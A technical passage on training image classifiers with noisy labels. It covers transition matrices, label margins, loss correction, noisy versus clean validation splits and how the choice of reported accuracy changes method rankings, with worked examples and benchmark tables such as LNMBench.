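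The margin of a whole class is a useful guide only if the errors fall on its images at random. Drory and colleagues also divided each class into clusters of similar images and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. With 20% of MNIST labels wrong in this way, accuracy was about 80%, compared with nearly 100% when they scattered the same share of errors at random. A class with a fifth of its labels flipped has a margin of 0.6, which looks safe, but the margin inside the corrupted cluster is −1.

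### A hundred random labels for every clean one

Networks can sometimes classify well even when most of their training labels are wrong. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) kept the clean MNIST labels and, for each one, added up to 100 copies of training images with labels drawn at random from all ten digits. With 100 copies per clean label, only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. A four-layer convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images, but a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40%.

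In that experiment, the correct label had a probability of 11/101 and each wrong label 10/101, a difference of only about 0.01. At that margin, it takes about 2,100 labels per digit for the correct label's expected lead over any one wrong label to equal one standard deviation. Diluting all 60,000 images a hundredfold produces far more than that, some six million labels in total or about 600,000 per digit. An ordinary benchmark keeps the total at 60,000, so with the same probabilities a digit would have about 650 correct labels and 590 of each wrong kind, a lead of less than two standard deviations.

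Ordinary benchmarks use a fixed dataset, so raising the noise rate both adds wrong labels and removes correct ones. Rolnick and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these two effects, and concluded that losing the correct labels does more harm.

They also measured how much data the network needed to reach 90% accuracy. It needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty. The total number of labels rises from 22,000 to 510,000, a 23-fold increase. The rough count rises 17-fold, from 33 to 561, which is close for such a simple formula.

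In a test with 2,500 clean labels, the results were almost identical whether the noisy examples came from the same 2,500 images or from the rest of MNIST. The test addressed the possible objection that the network had no single wrong label to memorise, because it saw each image many times with different labels.

Another experiment used 20 noisy labels per clean one and made one wrong label increasingly common until it was as frequent as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two were nearly equal. With over a million labels, even a very small margin between them was enough to maintain that accuracy. These results are from 2017 and the networks were small, but the same arithmetic applies to newer networks. The results give no reason to expect similar robustness from a few thousand images.

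### A positive margin is not an invertible matrix

A network that learns the most common label fails when the margin is negative, but the noisy labels may still contain information about the true classes. If the transition matrix is invertible, someone who knows it can calculate the proportions of true classes from the proportions of noisy labels.

Wei and Liu (2020), in *When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise*, used a matrix that shows the difference. In their heavy "sparse" noise on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the classes form five pairs. For the digits 0 and 1 the probabilities are:

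| True class | Labelled 0 | Labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The margin is −0.4 for the 0s and +0.6 for the 1s. Both digits are usually labelled 1, so a network that learns the most common label gets one digit of each pair right and scores about 50%. On MNIST, the cross-entropy baseline scored 48.55% with the sparse matrix and 93.25% with heavy uniform noise. The overall noise rates were not very different. The sparse matrix makes 45% of labels wrong, while for uniform noise the paper's text gives about 55% and its printed matrix implies about 42%.

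The sparse matrix is still invertible, because each two-by-two block has determinant 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.10. In a group of similar images, about 30% carry the label 0 if the images show a 0, and about 20% do if they show a 1. Anyone who knows the matrix can classify the group by checking which of these shares is closer to the observed one.

Backward correction does this by changing the loss. If L₀ and L₁ are the ordinary losses with labels 0 and 1, multiplying by the inverse matrix replaces the loss for an image labelled 0 with 8L₀ − 7L₁, and the loss for an image labelled 1 with −2L₀ + 3L₁. For an image whose true label is 0, the average loss is then 0.3(8L₀ − 7L₁) + 0.7(−2L₀ + 3L₁), which equals L₀, the loss on the clean label.

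The large weights also put small subsets at a disadvantage, because they increase the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) proves that correcting for a known, invertible corruption leaves the rate of learning unchanged, so the bound on the error still shrinks as 1/√n with n examples. But the bound is proportional to the largest value the corrected loss can take. If the original loss lies between 0 and 1 and the corrected loss can reach 8, the same guarantee takes 8² = 64 times as many examples.

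The matrix must also be known or estimated. When Wei and Liu estimated it from the noisy data, backward correction scored 55.86% on MNIST and forward correction 49.67%, little better than the baseline. In the MNIST experiment of Patrini and colleagues at N = 0.6, the matrix was also invertible with negative margins (−0.2 for the affected digits), and forward correction again worked well only with the true matrix. Showing that the group in which 30% of the labels are "0" is the one containing the 0s takes a further assumption or some clean labels, in addition to the noisy labels.

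A matrix can also have positive margins and no inverse, as in this invented example:

| True class | Labelled shirt | Labelled coat | Labelled pullover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Coat | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Pullover | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Every class has a margin of 0.10, so with enough data a network can learn to recognise clear pictures of all three. But the third row is the average of the first two, so an ambiguous picture that is equally likely to be a shirt or a coat gets the same mixture of labels as a definite pullover, and no correction can separate the two.

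### When ignoring the noise is optimal

If every margin is positive, a method that ignores the noise may do well. In *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) showed that, under several conditions, ignoring the noise is the best one can do.

Their measure of difficulty, relative signal strength, extends the margin to ambiguous images. For a given image, it divides the most probable noisy label's lead over each other label by the corresponding lead in clean data, and takes the smallest ratio. For an unambiguous image the clean lead is 1, so the signal strength equals the margin, or zero if the margin is negative.

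Suppose the signal strength exceeds some value κ on all but a fraction ε of images. They compared two bounds on the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible classifier:

- No method that sees only n noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε(K − 1)/K plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n).
- A method that ignores the noise, and picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements with the noisy labels, has an expected excess error of at most ε plus a term proportional to √(V/n)/κ, leaving out logarithmic factors. V measures the capacity of the family of classifiers it chooses from.

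The bounds nearly match, so ignoring the noise is close to optimal in the worst case. As with the rough count, halving the signal strength requires about four times as many labels for the same guarantee.

The lower bound is a worst-case result, so it applies only to methods that must handle every problem of the given difficulty without further information. A method that knows the transition matrix can do better, as with the 0s and 1s above. In that example, the signal strength is zero for half of the classes, so ε is about one half on a balanced test set, and the guarantee for ignoring the noise is nearly worthless.

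The error from ε disappears when the noise never changes which label is most probable. Zhu and colleagues give exact conditions for this. If every image has one certain true class, the correct label must be more probable than any other label for every class and every image, which means the margin is positive everywhere. The noise can still be asymmetric and vary between images.

If images can be ambiguous, symmetric noise below (K − 1)/K is the only kind guaranteed to preserve the most probable label on any dataset. For example, suppose a blurry picture has a 55% chance of being a shirt and a 45% chance of being a coat. If labellers call 20% of shirts coats but never call coats shirts, the picture gets the label "coat" with probability 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.56. Coat is now the more probable label, even though the margin for shirts is 0.6. Two-class symmetric noise at 20% would leave "shirt"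 ahead, at 53%. Ambiguity probably matters more on Fashion-MNIST, which has similar garments, than on MNIST.

The upper bound also requires a family of classifiers that includes the best predictor of the noisy labels and has a small capacity relative to the number of examples. A large network that can memorise its whole training set fails the second requirement, which makes the bound useless. In their experiments, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST with symmetric noise kept its accuracy until close to 90% of the labels were wrong and then collapsed, as the theory predicts. A 50-layer network trained from start to finish on noisy CIFAR-10 labels lost accuracy steadily as the noise increased.

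They therefore recommend getting image features without using the noisy labels, for instance from a network pretrained on other images, and fitting only a simple linear classifier to the noisy labels. With this method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed nearly flat as symmetric noise increased. The level of accuracy depended on the quality of the features, so a comparison with a network trained from scratch tests the pretraining as well as noise tolerance.

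## Validation splits with noisy or clean labels

Before the final test, experimenters usually choose settings and a stopping point using a validation split, a set of images held out of training. If they corrupt the labels before setting the split aside, it has about the same share of wrong labels as the rest of the training set. If they set the split aside first and corrupt only the remaining labels, it stays clean.

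Corrupting the labels before splitting off the validation set is closer to real use, because a naturally noisy dataset has no clean subset to hold out. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) tunes its classifiers on noisy validation labels because a clean split would need manual labelling.

### What accuracy on noisy labels measures

Clean accuracy is the share of images on which a model's prediction matches the clean label, and noisy accuracy is the share on which it matches the noisy one. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, illustrate the difference with eight web pictures labelled "chihuahua", four of which show muffins. A model that classifies every picture correctly has a noisy accuracy of 50%.

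For symmetric noise, a simple formula connects the two. Take a model with clean accuracy a, a noise rate r and K classes.

- On a share a of the images, the prediction is right. It matches the noisy label if the label survived the corruption, which has probability 1 − r.
- On the other images, the prediction is one particular wrong class. It matches the noisy label only if the label flipped to exactly that class, which has probability r/(K − 1).

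Adding the two cases gives a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r/(K − 1). Collecting the terms in a leaves a multiplied by 1 − rK/(K − 1), which is the margin from the previous section. Therefore:

**expected noisy accuracy = r/(K − 1) + margin × clean accuracy**

If the corruption can leave a label unchanged, the first term becomes r/K and the margin becomes 1 − r. Both versions of the formula apply only to images the model did not train on, because a network may have memorised the noisy labels of its training images.

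Toner and Storkey derived the same relation in terms of error rates. They checked it by training a network on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise and plotting noisy against clean accuracy after every epoch. The points lay almost exactly on the predicted line, which runs from 4% noisy accuracy for a model that is always wrong to 64% for a perfect one.

A perfect model scores 1 − r, and no model can beat that in expectation if the margin is positive. A validation score well above 1 − r therefore suggests a mistake, such as validation images that also appear in the training set.

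### A two-point gap under heavy noise

Because the formula is a straight line with a positive slope, the better of two models also has the higher expected noisy accuracy. But the expected gap between their noisy accuracies is only the gap between their clean accuracies multiplied by the margin. Suppose an experimenter keeps three Fashion-MNIST classes (18,000 training images), applies 60% symmetric noise and holds out a fifth of the images. The margin is then 0.10 and r/(K − 1) is 0.30.

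| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82% | 80% | 2 points |
| Expected noisy accuracy | 38.2% | 38.0% | 0.2 points |

With 3,600 validation images, the standard error of each noisy accuracy is √(0.38 × 0.62/3,600), about 0.8 points, or four times the gap. Both models are scored on the same images, so their chance errors partly cancel. If they disagree on 15% of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, and model A scores higher only about 65% of the time. With clean labels on the same images, it would score higher more than 99.9% of the time.

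The formula from the previous section, (p + q)/(p − q)², also gives roughly how many noisy validation labels are needed to replace one clean label when comparing two models. Only images on which the two models disagree help show which is better. On most of those images one model is right, and the noisy label matches the right prediction with probability p and the wrong one with probability q, so finding the better model is the same problem as finding the more common label.

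| Symmetric noise | Noisy labels worth one clean label | Clean equivalent of 3,600 noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, ten classes | 1.4 | 2,600 |
| 40%, ten classes | 2.1 | 1,700 |
| 60%, ten classes | 4.2 | 860 |
| 60%, three classes | 70 | 51 |

With ten classes, a noisy split is somewhat less precise than a clean one but still useful. In the three-class example, it is about as informative as 51 clean labels, which a person could produce by hand in a few minutes.

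### How asymmetric noise reverses the order

Under symmetric noise, all wrong predictions have the same chance of matching the noisy label. Under pair flip they do not. Suppose 40% of each class's labels move to the next class, and compare two models that make different kinds of mistakes:

| | Clean accuracy | Errors | Expected noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 10%, all in the flip direction | 0.90 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 58.0% |
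| Model D | 92% | 8%, all towards other classes | 0.92 × 0.6 = 55.2% |

Model D is two points more accurate than model C on clean labels but scores 2.8 points lower on noisy ones. Model C's mistakes all fall in the class that the corruption favours, so 40% of them match the noisy label, while none of model D's do. Model C could misclassify up to 24% of the images before its noisy accuracy fell to model D's. A larger noisy validation split would only make the experimenter more certain of the wrong choice.

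The example is extreme because real models make both kinds of error, but the same bias affects the comparisons these benchmarks are designed for. A network trained on pair-flipped labels learns some of the flips and repeats them on new images. A method that resists the noise makes fewer of these errors, so a larger share of its remaining errors are predictions of other wrong classes. Each of those lowers expected accuracy on the noisy split three times as much as a flip error does.

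Toner and Storkey proved that symmetric noise below the (K − 1)/K limit is the only kind for which noisy accuracy ranks the best model first for every dataset and every set of models. When they fitted decision trees of increasing depth to data with 42% pairwise noise, the depth with the highest noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18% below the best available.

A neural network behaved much better on the same data, with noisy and clean accuracy peaking at almost the same epoch. Toner and Storkey compared stopping on noisy labels with stopping on clean ones, using six loss functions on ten noisy datasets. In 93% of cases, the noisy split did at least as well or the results overlapped within their standard deviations. With cross-entropy on symmetrically corrupted MNIST, the final test accuracies were 88.4% and 88.3%. Overlap is a lenient standard with only three runs, since 72.8 ± 2.6 and 74.2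 ± 1.0 on asymmetric Fashion-MNIST count as a match. Still, the agreement was better than they expected, and they say their theory does not explain it.

One likely reason is that they were choosing between epochs of a single run. As a network memorises pair-flipped labels, it makes more errors in the flip direction. Each of these errors lowers both clean and noisy accuracy, though noisy accuracy by less, so both start to fall at about the same time. Different methods can differ in the kind of errors they make as well as the number, as models C and D do. Good results for choosing an epoch therefore don't establish that a noisy split can rank methods.

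The two stopping methods also began to give different accuracies where the margins turned negative. On Fashion-MNIST with symmetric noise, this happened above a 90% noise rate, and on MNIST with asymmetric noise, it happened at 33%.

If the transition matrix is known, backward correction can remove the bias from the validation scores, though the corrected scores vary more from sample to sample.

### What a "reliable" noisy validation set guarantees

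Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a theorem from which they conclude that a noisy validation set is reliable. At first sight this contradicts the reversal above. The theorem has three conditions:

- The probability of each flip depends only on the true class, not on the image.
- Every margin is positive.
- Some classifier in the family under consideration gets every image right.

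Under these conditions, a perfect classifier has the highest possible noisy accuracy, which is one minus the noise rate. Any classifier whose noisy accuracy approaches this ceiling also approaches perfect clean accuracy. Their appendix makes the second part precise:

**clean error ≤ (ceiling − noisy accuracy) / smallest margin**

The proof starts from a general version of the noisy-accuracy formula, which multiplies the share of images with true class i and predicted class j by T_ij, then sums over all i and j. Correcting one wrong prediction replaces a T_ij with the larger T_ii, a gain of at least the smallest margin. A model only slightly below the ceiling therefore cannot have many errors.

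Models C and D meet all the conditions. At 40% pair flip, the ceiling is 60% and every margin is 0.2. Model C is 2.0 points below the ceiling, so its clean error can be at most 10%, and it is exactly 10%. Model D is 4.8 points below, which allows a clean error of up to 24%, but its actual error is 8%. The reversal is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a perfect classifier ranks first but does not guarantee the order of imperfect ones. That may be enough on MNIST, where good networks are nearly perfect. On a small Fashion-MNIST subset with heavy noise, however, every candidate may be well below the ceiling.

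A second theorem from Chen and colleagues relates the size of the validation split to the error in measured accuracy. With n noisy validation images, the measured accuracy of a given model exceeds its expected noisy accuracy by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For 1,000 images and δ = 0.01, this margin is 4.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that even a small noisy split is reliable for choosing models.

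That conclusion seems too strong when the margin is small. The 4.8 points refer to noisy accuracy, and dividing by the margin converts them to clean error. This gives 24 points at 40% pair flip, and 48 points with three classes and 60% symmetric noise. The bound also applies only to one model fixed in advance. Picking the best of 200 saved models requires a bound that holds for all of them at once, which widens it from 4.8 to about 7.0 points.

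Their experiments are more encouraging than these worst-case figures. On Clothing1M, a set of shopping pictures with natural label errors, they chose the training epoch once with 14,000 clean images and once with 14,000 noisy ones. With cross-entropy, test accuracy was 68.99% after clean selection and 69.12% after noisy selection. With DivideMix, averaging the predictions of its two networks, it was 74.65% and 74.18%. These differences may be due to chance, since the cross-entropy scores at the last epoch, which involved no selection, also differed by 0.14 points between the two set-ups. Noisy selection worked about as well as clean selection even though natural errors probably depend on the image, which makes the theorem's first condition unlikely to hold. But the experiments again tested only the choice between epochs of one method.

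### A measured reversal on CIFAR10H

In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) found a reversal between two methods on CIFAR10H, which adds about 51 human labels to each CIFAR-10 test image. They trained one network with Co-teaching and another after self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels. They deliberately regularised the second network less, expecting it to cope worse with the harder noise.

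The training set had 10,000 images and the evaluation set 50,000. In one experiment the noise was symmetric, and in the other it was instance-dependent, with the same dependence of errors on images in both sets. The noise rate was 40% each time. With instance-dependent noise, average accuracies over three draws of the labels, in per cent, were:

| Evaluation labels | Co-teaching | Self-supervised |
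|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.91 | 65.76 |
| Noisy (40% wrong) | 45.93 | 46.50 |
| After relabelling 10% of the images | 49.97 | 49.90 |
| After relabelling 20% of the images | 55.87 | 55.28 |

The worse network scored 0.6 points higher on noisy labels, although its true accuracy was 4.2 points lower. The standard deviations of the noisy scores were 0.10 and 0.13, so an unlucky draw is not a plausible explanation for the reversal. Every margin was still positive, but positive margins do not guarantee the correct ranking when label errors depend on the image.

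Bernhardt and colleagues explain that a model can learn the pattern of errors in its training labels and then agree with the same errors in the evaluation labels. The formula for symmetric noise gives a rough estimate of how much this raised each network's noisy accuracy. It predicts 43.3% for Co-teaching and 41.0% for the self-supervised network. Co-teaching exceeded its prediction by 2.7 points and the self-supervised network by 5.5. Some of this excess could come from similar classes being confused more often, regardless of the image, but either way the self-supervised network, the worse of the two, agreed with more of the wrong labels.

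Symmetric noise has no pattern to learn, and the formula fits almost perfectly. The Co-teaching network in that experiment had an accuracy of 73.32% on clean labels. The formula therefore predicts 45.18% on noisy labels, and the measured value was 45.19%.

Relabelling removed the reversal, but slowly. After they relabelled the 10% of evaluation images most likely to be wrong, the two networks were tied. After 20%, Co-teaching led by 0.6 points, still far less than the true gap. They recommend spending a relabelling budget on the evaluation set until its quality is acceptable, and only then on the training set.

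### Noisy and clean sets of different sizes

A validation set can also guide training. In *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) use one to correct wrong training labels. A network pretrained without labels first turns each image into a list of features. They then split the noisy training set in two at random, fit a linear classifier to the first part and compare its predictions with the labels of the second. They adjust the labels of the first part to reduce the mismatch, then repeat with a new random split.

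Earlier methods of this type used a separate clean set as the second part, usually 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues tested clean sets of various sizes in their own procedure. The noisy validation data corrected labels better than 1,000 clean images did, for both symmetric and asymmetric noise. It performed about as well as 1,500 to 3,000 clean images and worse than larger clean sets.

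By default, Wang and colleagues use half of the training set, or 25,000 images, as the noisy validation part. If they kept that default here, each clean label was worth roughly 8 to 17 noisy ones. For ranking two models, the exchange rate above would be 2.4 at a nominal 50% symmetric noise and 9 at 80%, when the randomly drawn label can be the clean one. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the corrected labels and did not rank models. Their procedure also redraws the split many times, so most labels are eventually used for validation, whereas an ordinary split stays fixed. Their result therefore does not show that a noisy split of 3,600 images can replace 1,500 clean ones when choosing between methods.

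### Is a clean validation split a fair assumption?

One argument for a clean split is that many real projects could obtain one. Anyone who plans to rely on a classifier needs some trustworthy labels to test it, and collecting a few hundred more may take little extra work. A clean split also avoids the reversals described above. If all methods use it only to choose settings, it shows more accurately how well each can perform when well tuned.

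The case against is that the benchmark is supposed to simulate a situation without clean labels. And a person who did have them would hardly use them only for choosing settings. In the three-class example, 3,600 validation images with both clean and noisy labels would also allow a method to:

- **Estimate the transition matrix.** Each class has about 1,200 images, so counting how often a clean label turned into each noisy one gives every entry with a standard error of at most 1.4 points. Forward correction would then not depend on an estimate from noisy labels alone, which cost it most of its advantage in the MNIST experiment of Patrini and colleagues.
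- **Correct or reweight the training labels.** After a trial update, the method checks whether the loss on the clean images fell, and adjusts the labels or weights of the training examples accordingly.
- **Train on the clean images directly**, either together with the noisy ones or in a final round after them.

A method that does any of this is solving an easier problem than one that sees only noisy labels. In a table compiled by Wang and colleagues, DMLP, a label-correction method that uses extra images with clean labels, scores 92.8% on CIFAR-10 at 90% symmetric noise. DivideMix, which uses no clean labels, scores 76.0%. Readers cannot tell how much of the 17-point difference comes from the clean labels rather than the method. At 20% noise, DivideMix leads with 96.1% against 94.7%, so clean labels do not guarantee higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues' own method reaches 95.0% at 90% noise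 without clean labels.

A fair comparison gives every method the same clean labels and includes a baseline that trains on them. *LiLAW* (2025) proposes a method for weighting training examples and tests it on a version of CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. The method scored 75.20% both with and without a clean validation set, so it did not depend on clean validation labels in this test. Training only on the correctly labelled half of the data gave 74.34%, so the method also gained something from the mislabelled half.

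Clean labels can also influence the results of a method that does not itself use them. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) examines rules for when to stop training that use neither clean labels nor held-out data. However, it chose among 16 such rules by ranking them on their loss on half of the test set, which has clean labels. It then evaluated the chosen rule on other images and seeds, and it acknowledges that the selection may still have biased the results in that rule's favour. A practitioner with only noisy labels could not have chosen the rule this way.

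Some methods don't need a validation split. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) introduces Label Wave, which tracks how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training at the first local minimum. All the images then remain available for training, which matters most in small subsets. Holding out 10% of 1,000 images gives only 100 validation labels. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a model with 90% clean accuracy then has a noisy validation accuracy with a standard error of 5 points, equivalent to 9 points of clean accuracy. Holding out more images reduces that error but leaves fewer for training.

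## Tuning and the choice of which accuracy to report

A network changes with every epoch, so a single training run yields as many test accuracies as it has epochs. Studies usually report one or more of the following:

- best accuracy, the highest test accuracy at any epoch;
- last accuracy, the test accuracy at the end of training, often averaged over the final five or ten epochs;
- validation-selected accuracy, the test accuracy at the epoch where accuracy on a validation split peaks.

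Peak and final accuracy are usually close when the training labels are clean. When the labels are noisy, many methods first learn the correct pattern, then lose accuracy as they memorise wrong labels, so the choice of measure can affect which method ranks first.

### Two curves and three verdicts

Here are invented accuracies, in per cent, for two methods trained on ten classes with 40% symmetric noise. The validation split has 1,000 noisy labels.

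| Epoch | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, clean test | 80 | 88 | 86 | 82 | 74 | 66 |
| Method 1, noisy validation | 49.4 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 41.6 |
| Method 2, clean test | 70 | 79 | 83 | 85 | 87 | 87 |
| Method 2, noisy validation | 43.0 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 53.1 | 52.6 |

Method 1 has the higher best accuracy, 88% to 87%. However, its noisy validation accuracy peaks slightly too late, at epoch 30, which can easily happen by chance with 1,000 labels. Method 2 therefore has the higher validation-selected accuracy, 87% to 86%. Method 2's last accuracy is also higher, by 21 points.

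Best accuracy is the highest test accuracy a method reaches during training, and finding it requires clean test labels. Validation-selected accuracy is the test accuracy a user would get by choosing the stopping point with a validation split. Last accuracy is the test accuracy at the end of training, so it depends on the length of the schedule. If both runs had ended at epoch 30, method 1 would have led 86% to 83%.

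Real curves can peak even earlier. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 images with human labels, about 40% of them wrong. Average test error over eight runs was lowest near epoch 5. They also averaged the weights saved up to each epoch within each run, then combined the predictions of the eight averaged networks. The combination's error was lowest near epoch 60. An experimenter who stopped both near epoch 5 would badly underrate weight averaging.

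### Why best accuracy flatters unstable methods

The single-network curves from Ranjan and colleagues also fluctuated wildly between epochs, while the averaged ones were smooth. Fluctuation alone raises best accuracy. Suppose two methods both average about 85% over 100 epochs, one with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between epochs and the other with 1.5. The largest of 100 independent normal draws is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best accuracies would be roughly 85.8% and 88.8%. Accuracies at neighbouring epochs are similar, so there are fewer independent draws, but even with only ten, the less stable method's best accuracy would be about 1.8 points higher.

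Part of such a peak in test accuracy is due to chance in the choice of test images and would disappear on new ones. The rest may be a real improvement, but a user without clean labels has no way to find the epoch where it occurs.

Averaging over the last epochs avoids this bias, since nobody picks those epochs by their scores. Han and colleagues averaged test accuracy over the last ten of 200 epochs for Co-teaching. *DivideMix* reported both the best test accuracy and the average over the last ten epochs for every method. These two papers probably did much to establish current practice, because later studies often copy scores from earlier tables and then have to use the same measure. Reporting both numbers is more informative than reporting either alone, since the gap between them shows how much accuracy a method loses if training isn't stopped in time. Neither number shows the accuracy a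 user would get by choosing the epoch with a validation split.

### All three accuracies in LNMBench

LNMBench, a benchmark from December 2025, reports all three. Ma, Hou and colleagues introduced it in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), which compares ten noise-tolerant methods and a cross-entropy baseline on seven medical datasets, with three seeds each. They selected epochs using noisy validation labels.

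The methods fall into four groups. T-Revision and VolMinNet estimate the transition matrix. SCE and CDR limit how much the network fits wrong labels, SCE through its loss function and CDR through how it updates the network's parameters. Co-teaching, Co-teaching+, CoDis and JoCoR train two networks and select examples that are probably clean. DISC and DivideMix also select examples, but they keep and relabel the rejected images.

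PathMNIST, the largest of the sets with artificial noise, has 89,996 training images of tissue in nine classes. These are the average accuracies at a 50% noise rate, in per cent:

| Method | Symmetric: best | Selected | Last | Instance-dependent: best | Selected | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.8 | 93.0 | 52.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 56.5 |
| T-Revision | 91.2 | 87.2 | 52.4 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
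| VolMinNet | 93.0 | 92.8 | 56.9 | 77.2 | 72.2 | 54.0 |
| SCE | 94.6 | 94.3 | 58.8 | 90.4 | **90.4** | 56.2 |
| CDR | 95.2 | **95.0** | 57.9 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 59.1 |
| Co-teaching | 92.8 | 87.7 | 82.8 | 91.9 | 89.6 | **86.5** |
| Co-teaching+ | 93.4 | 92.3 | **91.9** | 82.6 | 81.3 | 66.1 |
| CoDis | 94.4 | 88.3 | 80.1 | 91.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 |
| JoCoR | 91.2 | 90.0 | 49.8 | 81.3 | 71.1 | 54.5 |
| DISC | 93.8 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 86.8 | 84.1 | 82.1 |
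| DivideMix | **95.3** | 90.2 | 91.3 | **92.3** | 88.4 | 82.4 |

For each type of noise, a different method wins on each of the three accuracies. Under symmetric noise, the baseline comes fifth of eleven on best accuracy, third on validation-selected accuracy and tenth on last accuracy. The best accuracies span about four points, whereas the last accuracies span 42. For six of the eleven methods, including the baseline, best accuracy exceeds last accuracy by 36 to 42 points.

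Ma and colleagues conclude that SCE, CDR and the matrix-estimation methods are only effective at low noise rates. For symmetric noise, this depends on which accuracy is reported. The conclusion holds for accuracy at the end of training, but at 50% noise SCE and CDR have the two highest accuracies when training stops based on a noisy validation split.

Selecting by validation accuracy left Co-teaching, CoDis and DivideMix five to six points below their best test accuracy, but CDR and VolMinNet only 0.2 points below. With 10,004 validation images, sampling error in the noisy labels amounts to only about one point of clean accuracy. A likelier reason for the larger gaps is that the PathMNIST test images come from a different clinical centre than the training and validation images, so validation and test accuracy need not peak together. Unstable test accuracy would also widen the gap.

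The results at 90% symmetric noise show how misleading best accuracy can be. With nine classes, if the clean label is excluded from the draw, each example keeps its correct label with 10% probability and gets each wrong label with 11.25% probability. The paper describes the draw inconsistently, but the scores suggest that the clean label was excluded. Averaged over the eleven methods, last accuracy was 8.0% and validation-selected accuracy was 7.8%, both below the 11% expected from guessing, while best accuracy was 15.0%. CoDis had the highest best accuracy, 24.5%, and the lowest last accuracy, 1.6%.

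A few entries contradict the definitions. At 20% instance-dependent noise, for example, the baseline's validation-selected accuracy (93.39%) is higher than its best accuracy (93.34%). Differences of a tenth of a point in these tables are therefore meaningless.

### How the ranks change with the noise

For their overall ranking, Ma and colleagues averaged accuracy over the last five epochs. The leaders were:

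| Noise | Datasets | Highest average last accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | PathMNIST | Co-teaching+, DivideMix |
| Instance-dependent | PathMNIST, DermaMNIST, BloodMNIST, OrganCMNIST | Co-teaching, CoDis |
| Natural | DRTiD, Kaggle DR+, CheXpert | SCE, CDR |
| All three combined | All seven | Co-teaching, DISC |

These rows differ in class balance as well as noise type. Every set except PathMNIST has classes of very unequal size. On DermaMNIST, which contains skin-lesion images, methods that select examples did worse than the baseline at 20% instance-dependent noise and better at 50%. At the lower rate, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training and ended with zero accuracy on both. Correctly labelled examples of a rare class can have higher losses than mislabelled examples, so the method discards them as mislabelled.

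DRTiD has 1,600 retinal training photographs labelled by community health workers. On this dataset, the baseline beats all ten methods on best accuracy (61.5%) and validation-selected accuracy (59.4%). Its last accuracy is only 46.4%, and four methods beat that in the table, although the text mentions only SCE. On the naturally noisy datasets, validation selection gives lower accuracy than training to the end in 13 of the 33 combinations of method and dataset.

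Ma and colleagues also propose a modification, MedSSL, for DISC and DivideMix. On Kaggle DR+, another set of retinal photographs, MedSSL raised DivideMix's last accuracy from 54.0% to 63.1% but lowered its validation-selected accuracy from 67.4% to 62.7% and its best accuracy from 67.4% to 65.5%. Whether MedSSL appears to improve DivideMix on this dataset therefore depends on which accuracy a paper reports.

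There is still a good case that last accuracy is realistic. Ma and colleagues object that both best and last accuracy require access to the test set, but that is a fault only in best accuracy. An experimenter who fixes the final epoch in advance uses the test set only for measurement. The weakness of last accuracy is that a method scores lower if the training schedule is too long for it, so the result also depends on the choice of settings.

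### Three ways to choose settings

Every method has settings such as the learning rate (the size of each update), the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the number of epochs. Many methods also have settings of their own, such as q in Zhang and Sabuncu's loss. An experimenter can use the same settings at every noise rate, search for new ones at each rate, or copy them from other papers.

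LNMBench partly takes the last route, using the optimiser and learning rate recommended in each method's original paper. Good settings depend on the network, the data augmentation and the amount of data, so copying them is less neutral than it looks, though it takes little work. The problem is worst in small subsets. With 128 images per batch, 200 epochs on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 make about 78,000 updates, while 200 epochs on 1,000 images make 1,600. Co-teaching gradually increases the share of examples it discards over its first ten epochs. Those epochs make about 4,700 updates on full MNIST but only 80 on 1,000 images, which may be too few for the network to learn the common pattern that the method relies on.

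### An equal search for every loss

*Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2021) gives a rare comparison between a thorough search and a simpler one. It proposes two losses, JS and GJS. JS is based on a measure of the difference between two probability distributions and lies between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. GJS also rewards the network for making the same prediction on differently altered copies of an image. Englesson and Azizpour reimplemented the competing losses and trained networks with each loss in the same way, for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

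The search had two stages, both scored on a clean validation split with 10% of the training images:

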